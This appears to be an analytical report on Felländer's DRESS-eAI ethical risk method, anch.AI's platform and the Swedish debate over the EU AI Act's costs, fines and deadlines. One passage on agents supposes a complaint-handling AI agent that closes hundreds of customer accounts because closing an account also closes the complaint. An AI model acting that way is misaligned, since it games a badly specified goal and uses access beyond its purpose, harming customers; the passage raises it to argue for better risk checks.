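DRESS-eAI compares well with a plain checklist. The best-known checklist in Europe is ALTAI, which has more than 100 self-assessment questions from the EU's expert group on AI. Gavornik, Podroužek and colleagues (2022), in *Utilising the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, worked with AI teams and found ALTAI's recommendations too general to act on. They proposed adding an analysis of who is affected, a map of data flows, and a table of risks with likelihood, impact and countermeasures. DRESS-eAI already has the analysis and the risk table in some form, and it adds named owners. It also gives lawyers, personnel staff and business managers their own questions, which is a practical answer to the silo problem Felländer describes.

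Two newer methods address DRESS-eAI's weaknesses in opposite ways. *Impact Matters!* (Züger, State and Winter, 2026) describes a method that uses outside auditors. They hold at least four interviews with the people who run and build a system, covering 218 mostly open questions, and can also interview users or people the system affects. They ask for technical documents, then rate the project on 32 criteria using a five-step scale. This makes it harder for respondents to simply give a convenient "yes". The method also covers energy and emissions, which DRESS-eAI does not. However, it depends on organisations agreeing to take part, and the team had completed only two audits when it submitted the paper.

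In their 2025 conference paper *Towards Trustworthy AI in Critical Systems*, De Santis and Esposito instead suggest numerical measures for legal duties. For non-discrimination, these include equalized odds, which requires a model to have the same error rates for each group. In the bank example, a team using this measure would have to report the 9 and 4 per cent figures. De Santis and Esposito tried the approach on a medical decision-support system under simulated stress. People would still have to decide which gap is acceptable and whether the bank should use the model at all, so such measurements would work best as a supplement to the workshops.

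In *Ethical risk assessment of AI in practice*, Murashova, Bergsjø and colleagues (2026) propose a three-step qualitative method that uses structured discussion. They developed and tested it with Norwegian businesses and public bodies.

### The commercial platform

The product anch.AI sold differs from the published method. Felländer's 2024 slides show five steps, from screening to reporting, instead of six phases. Stakeholder engagement, phase E of the published method, is no longer a separate step. The 2022 paper already noted that the free online version did not fully support this phase, and the gender equality report mentions it only as something an agency may have reason to do at the end. This is a serious loss, because it was the only phase in which people outside the organisation could correct its view of the harm.

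Felländer's 2023 slides also have a shorter list of six risks, which leaves out information security and access to public services. She does not explain why. Companies usually have separate tools for security, and access to public services matters little to most private-sector customers, though it matters a great deal to clients such as a tax agency.

At its launch, the platform still relied on self-assessment questions for screening, according to ESG News' *anch.AI Launches Ethical AI Governance Platform*. The 2024 slides add "quantitative audits" and behavioural data but give no details of either. The merger with Fairly AI should help, because an automated test agent of the kind that firm offers could run the bank's model on test cases and calculate the gap in error rates, whatever the developer had answered. But the merger announcement that Benhamou Global Ventures reposted includes no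 test results and does not explain what happens when a test contradicts the questionnaire.

### General-purpose models and agents

The four pitfalls date from a time when an organisation typically trained a model on its own data for one task. Many organisations now build on a general-purpose model from a supplier. One question in the scan is whether the groups in the data set match the population where the system will operate. A company that rents a language model often cannot know. It can answer "not sure", which records the problem, but its staff cannot solve it. Felländer recognised the difficulty in 2023, when she listed privacy, bias and a lack of contextual understanding among the challenges of governing ChatGPT and similar applications whose suppliers disclose neither the training data nor the model.

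The pitfalls in DRESS-eAI are harder to apply to agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves. A retailer might tell an agent to clear a backlog of complaints and give it access to customer accounts. If the agent finds that closing an account also closes the complaint, it could close hundreds of accounts and cut customers off from things they have paid for. This could happen even if the training data were representative and the developers unprejudiced. The closest pitfall is "immature AI", but Felländer and colleagues define it by insufficient training and poor data that lead to bad recommendations, whereas the harm here would come from a badly specified goal and too much access.

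One of the questions Felländer and colleagues published asks the business owner whether the organisation could detect a malfunctioning system and shut it down before it harms anyone, and that question would still be useful. For agents, the scan would also need to cover which accounts and tools the system can reach, which actions require a person's approval, and who can reverse them. Felländer and colleagues say they are still collecting evidence on whether their categories are complete, so they could add a fifth pitfall.

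## Does the EU AI Act help or burden companies?

Felländer has supported the AI Act since it was a proposal. She expects it to help European companies because she thinks people will trust AI that complies with it. Swedish industry groups expect high costs and fear that companies will develop their AI elsewhere. Neither side can point to results yet, because the duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit do not apply until December 2027.

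### What Felländer expects from the Act

Felländer already predicted a competitive edge for European companies in the 2021 talk that TBTech reported. A year later, in her article on nj.se, she called the Act "a new GDPR moment". The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU privacy law that made companies find out what personal data they held. She expected the AI Act to bring extensive reporting and auditing in finance, transport, education, recruitment, the courts and the public sector. She also thought the Act could hold companies back if they treated it as a burden.

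She is more confident in her recent interview with Hyperight, where she says the Act "will not hamper innovation" or slow AI adoption. She also says that "with AI Governance support" it will guide European companies towards business models that people can trust.

Asenion sells that support, so Felländer has a direct commercial interest in companies taking the Act seriously. Her condition also makes the claim hard to test, because she could always say that a struggling company lacked the right help. Her opponents have interests too, since the industry groups represent companies that will pay for compliance. Not everyone who advises companies on AI agrees with her about how easily companies can adapt. In *The EU's AI Reset Is the Right Path*, Sofie Perslow, head of AI at the consultancy HiQ, backed the EU's decision to revise and delay the Act.

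Felländer does not appear to have commented publicly on the delay. She has discussed the Act and the reasons for regulating AI on a Halmstad University podcast.

### Her advice on preparing

Felländer tells companies to review all their AI systems to find which ones they will have to explain to the authorities. They should then classify each system by its intended purpose, because that largely determines whether it is high-risk. Technical, legal and business staff have to agree on the result.

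Suppose a recruitment firm uses a language model to draft job adverts, which brings few duties under the Act. Its recruiters then start pasting in CVs and asking the model to rank the applicants. A lawyer would recognise this new use as high-risk, but the engineers still see the same model, and perhaps only the recruiters' manager knows about the change.

This is sound advice, and an inventory costs little compared with redesigning a product. Companies do struggle with classification. The white paper *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) draws on interviews about the Act, and one interviewee did not know whether her products were prohibited, high-risk or low-risk. The classification affected her development time, her budget and how long a sale took.

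Companies also need to establish their role under the Act, which Felländer's article does not discuss. The Act sets separate duties for the "provider" that develops a system and the "deployer" that uses it. A company that buys a general model and trains it further on its own data may not know which it is. Felländer's DRESS-eAI method does not resolve this, since it was never a full compliance check.

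Companies can also get an early assessment from the Swedish research institute RISE. The manufacturer Gimic was the first company to try the service. Anders Cederlund, a project manager there, said it gave them a clear report on where they stood and what to do next. His comment comes from RISE's own website, but it suggests that companies value this kind of help.

### The AI Act Governance Sandbox

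Before the Act applied, anch.AI offered an "AI Act Governance Sandbox". The company's profile on AI4Europe describes the sandbox as a safe environment for testing how the new rules would affect a customer's AI projects, and as a forum for sharing knowledge and good practice.

"Sandbox" has a narrower meaning in the Act. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), a public authority sets one up and supervises companies while they develop and test a system for a limited time under an agreed plan. A private company can help its customers practise but cannot give them a regulator's view of their system.

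The company does not appear to have published any results from its sandbox, such as how many organisations took part or what they changed. *Sandboxing the AI Act* (2023), by the trade association DIGITALEUROPE, reports the results of a similar exercise with nine European start-ups and smaller companies. The participants were cautiously optimistic about the need for regulation but wanted many improvements before they could comply or work out the effect on their business. They also expected compliance to vary between countries, with Scandinavia among the places with strong regulatory systems.

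*The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026) argues that regulators and companies often lack the technical tools to exchange evidence about how a system performs.

### Fines and deadlines

The fines Felländer cited in 2022 are out of date. She wrote that a company would face fines of up to 6 per cent of its revenue for prohibited AI and up to 4 per cent for breaches involving high-risk AI. Those figures came from the European Commission's 2021 proposal, and she simplified them slightly. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act* (2022) shows that the 6 per cent rate also applied to high-risk systems that broke the rules on data quality.

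The final maximum penalties are in *Chapter XII* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a copy of the Act's penalty rules as amended in 2026. The percentages are of worldwide annual turnover.

| Breach | 2021 proposal | Act today |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | €30 million or 6% | €35 million or 7% |
| Most duties for high-risk systems | €20 million or 4% | €15 million or 3% |
| Misleading information to authorities | €10 million or 2% | €7.5 million or 1% |

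So the top rate went up, but the rate for hiring and lending systems, which Felländer often uses as examples, went down.

The maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts for a large company and the lower for a small or medium-sized one. A company with a turnover of €1 billion could pay up to €30 million for breaking a duty for high-risk AI systems, and a start-up with a turnover of €10 million up to €300,000. Member states decide how far the fines apply to public bodies, which matters for clients such as the Swedish Tax Agency.

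When authorities set a fine, they must consider what technical and organisational measures the company had in place and what it did to reduce the harm. This slightly supports Felländer's case, because a company that can document a serious risk assessment may receive a smaller fine.

The deadlines have changed as well. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the most demanding ones. The main dates are now:

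- 2 February 2025: the first bans took effect, along with a duty to ensure that staff know enough about AI. The Omnibus has since weakened this to a duty to support their learning.
- 2 December 2026: bans took effect on certain AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.
- 2 December 2027: the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin, including those used in hiring, education and credit. The original date was 2 August 2026.
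- 2 August 2028: the same duties begin for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. This is a year later than planned.

The National Law Review warns companies not to mistake the Omnibus for a broad pause, and some duties already apply. But older systems get a generous exemption. If a bank launches a credit model in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, the high-risk duties will not apply to it. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities get no permanent exemption and must comply by 2 August 2030.

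Until the end of 2027, a company that uses a biased hiring model faces no fine under the AI Act's high-risk rules, which weakens Felländer's argument that ethical risk is business risk. The company could still be breaking discrimination or privacy law.

### The Swedish case against the Act

In 2021, when Felländer was predicting a competitive edge, Sweden's main business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, called the proposed Act risky for investment and competitiveness, though it accepted that regulation should build trust (*Swedish Enterprise calls for far-reaching revision of EU AI Act*, 2021). The federation has continued to ask for simpler rules in both the Act and the GDPR.

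TechSverige, which represents about 1,400 technology companies, worries that firms will move their AI work abroad. In *The warnings about AI are also about competitiveness*, its policy expert Fredrik Sand urged the government in 2024 to listen to Börje Ekholm, chief executive of the telecoms manufacturer Ericsson. Ekholm had warned that the company might put its AI development in America or India. Sand added that Apple's latest phone lacked some AI functions in Europe, and that the outgoing Commission had proposed 116 laws on digitalisation. Because about half of Sweden's GDP comes from exports, he thinks the country has more to lose than most if its industry adopts AI late.

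This argument is serious because a company like Ericsson can choose where to develop its systems, and Sweden would lose skills as well as jobs if it left. But Ekholm's warning is about what the company might do, and the missing phone functions could have had more to do with other EU laws, several of which Sand himself lists.

The government shared some of these concerns. Carl-Henric Svanberg, who chaired the government's AI Commission, thought it was too early for laws specific to AI, according to the consultancy Capgemini. In June 2025, Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson called on the EU to pause the Act because the common standards were not ready.

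Fredrik Erixon, who runs the Brussels think tank ECIPE, thinks pausing the AI Act would not go far enough. In *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?*, he accepts two arguments for a pause. Companies that do not know what the Act requires may not invest, so regulators could use the time to provide guidance. Europe also needs to catch up in AI, which is harder with muddled and restrictive rules. But he says a year or two would not be enough, and that delaying a bad law does not improve it. He would cancel the Act and write a better one, after reviewing how it interacts with the GDPR and the EU's other digital laws.

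He suspects that changing the AI Act alone would have little effect on the economy. If he is right, Felländer's claim that the Act will not hamper innovation may be roughly true, but because other laws already hamper it.

The industry groups now mostly want Sweden to apply the Act lightly. In its reply to a government consultation, TechSverige (2026) opposed fixed minimum fines and any national rules stricter than the EU's. Svenskt Näringsliv wants companies to have a chance to correct faults before authorities act. TechSverige concludes that the Act could strengthen citizens' trust if Sweden implements it well, but could become a "wet blanket" if it does not. Felländer used the same image in 2022, but she treated the outcome as the companies' choice, while TechSverige thinks it depends on the state.

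The groups also won a related dispute when the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which dealt with compensation for people harmed by AI systems. Sand (2025) welcomed the withdrawal in *En lättnadens suck inför nya AI-regler* because the proposal would have made companies disclose information they need to protect. The withdrawal also removes one way of making the polluter pay, which ought to concern Felländer.

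### Larsson on regulating a moving target

Felländer's co-author Stefan Larsson, a legal scholar at Lund University, is more cautious about the Act than she is. In *Reglering av AI*, Larsson (2023) discusses the "pacing problem" for Swedish business, the difficulty of timing laws for a technology that changes faster than they do. In *Flexibly unpredictable?*, Larsson (2025) describes the Act as an attempt to regulate a moving target. Lawmakers kept the Act flexible by leaving some difficult value judgements to the Commission and to later technical standards.

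The Act's flexibility burdens companies. For example, the Act requires a high-risk system to be accurate enough for its purpose, but engineers need a standard for measuring accuracy, and the standards came late. In the Omnibus, the European Union admitted that this delay, together with slow preparations by national authorities, had made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected".

A company that took Felländer's advice in 2022 could have listed and classified its systems, but it would not have known how to prove that they complied. Larsson's recommendations are mostly for the public sector: building up skills, getting authorities to work together, and having them actively explain what the law means.

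### Do the gains exceed the costs?

The disagreement comes down to whether companies gain more in trust and market access than they spend on compliance.

The Act's main benefit to companies is one set of rules across the EU instead of a different one in each country. Market access is a weaker argument for the Act, because companies could already sell AI in the EU. The rules also don't automatically favour European firms. RISE's *The AI Act is changing the landscape of artificial intelligence* explains that they cover anyone who puts an AI system on the European market, so American competitors face the same duties there. A European firm gains an advantage only if it can comply more cheaply or if customers elsewhere will also pay for compliance.

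The costs are uncertain. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Proposes New Artificial Intelligence Regulation* reported an early estimate of about 10 per cent of a high-risk system's value, but that figure is for the proposal, not the final law.

Compliance is a much greater burden for small companies, because much of the work is the same however many customers a company has. As an invented example, if compliance costs SEK 800,000 a year and each customer brings in a profit of SEK 40,000, a company needs 20 extra customers to cover that cost. A start-up with 40 customers would have to increase its customer numbers by 50 per cent, while a supplier with 2,000 would have to increase them by 1 per cent.

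The best recent evidence on how companies are coping with the Act comes from 15 interviews and a workshop that Hacker and colleagues held in September and October 2025. Participants included banks, manufacturers, technology firms and civil society groups, many of them German. Most welcomed the Act as a common standard that could build trust, which supports Felländer's view. Their main complaint was that it overlaps with other laws. The online bank N26 estimated that about 90 per cent of one assessment under the Act duplicated what German banking rules already required.

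Privacy law caused another problem by restricting the use of sensitive data, even to test for bias. The Omnibus has eased this restriction, so a bank that buys a credit model may now use data on ethnicity to check whether the model discriminates, but only where strictly necessary and with safeguards.

Other findings count against Felländer's view. Some companies were avoiding high-risk AI even when that meant losing business, and others reported longer development times and hesitant investors. Maria Zerhusen of the recruitment technology firm Empion said that companies trying to comply were "at a clear disadvantage" because others ignored the Act and nobody enforced it. Postponing the high-risk duties could prolong this competitive disadvantage. The sample is too small to show how common these problems are, but it is enough to reject the unqualified claim that the Act will not hamper innovation.

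Swedish evidence is more limited. Wagner, Gupta and colleagues interviewed six people at one company and three independent experts for a research poster. The interviewees were positive overall and saw benefits that included being able to plan ahead and being seen as trustworthy. They also expected a heavy workload and were unsure how much the Act covered.

Swedish companies use AI more than companies in almost any other EU country, though with no measurable effect on productivity so far, according to Gullström (2026) in *Forskaren*. Their high use of AI is weak support for Felländer's view, because the Act's duties most likely to slow companies down have not yet taken effect.

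### European sovereignty and small open models

Felländer also wants Europe to depend less on foreign technology companies. She told Hyperight that Europe should invest in its own AI capacity "at scale", starting with small, open models that protect the public interest and encourage innovation. Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computers, so a Swedish agency could use one without sending citizens' data to a supplier abroad. A small model would also be cheaper to run.

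The AI Act may burden companies. A small legal technology company told Hacker and colleagues that it had no real insight into how developers had trained open-source models, which made compliance extremely difficult in high-risk uses. Interviewees also noticed customers turning to large providers because they assumed those providers' products were more compliant. One manufacturer named Microsoft and Adobe as suppliers that took their obligations seriously.

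If customers keep doing this, the Act will strengthen some of the companies Felländer wants Europe to rely on less. European developers could make their models easier to use in high-risk systems by publishing detailed information about their training data and tests. That would raise their costs, and in the interview Felländer does not say who should pay.
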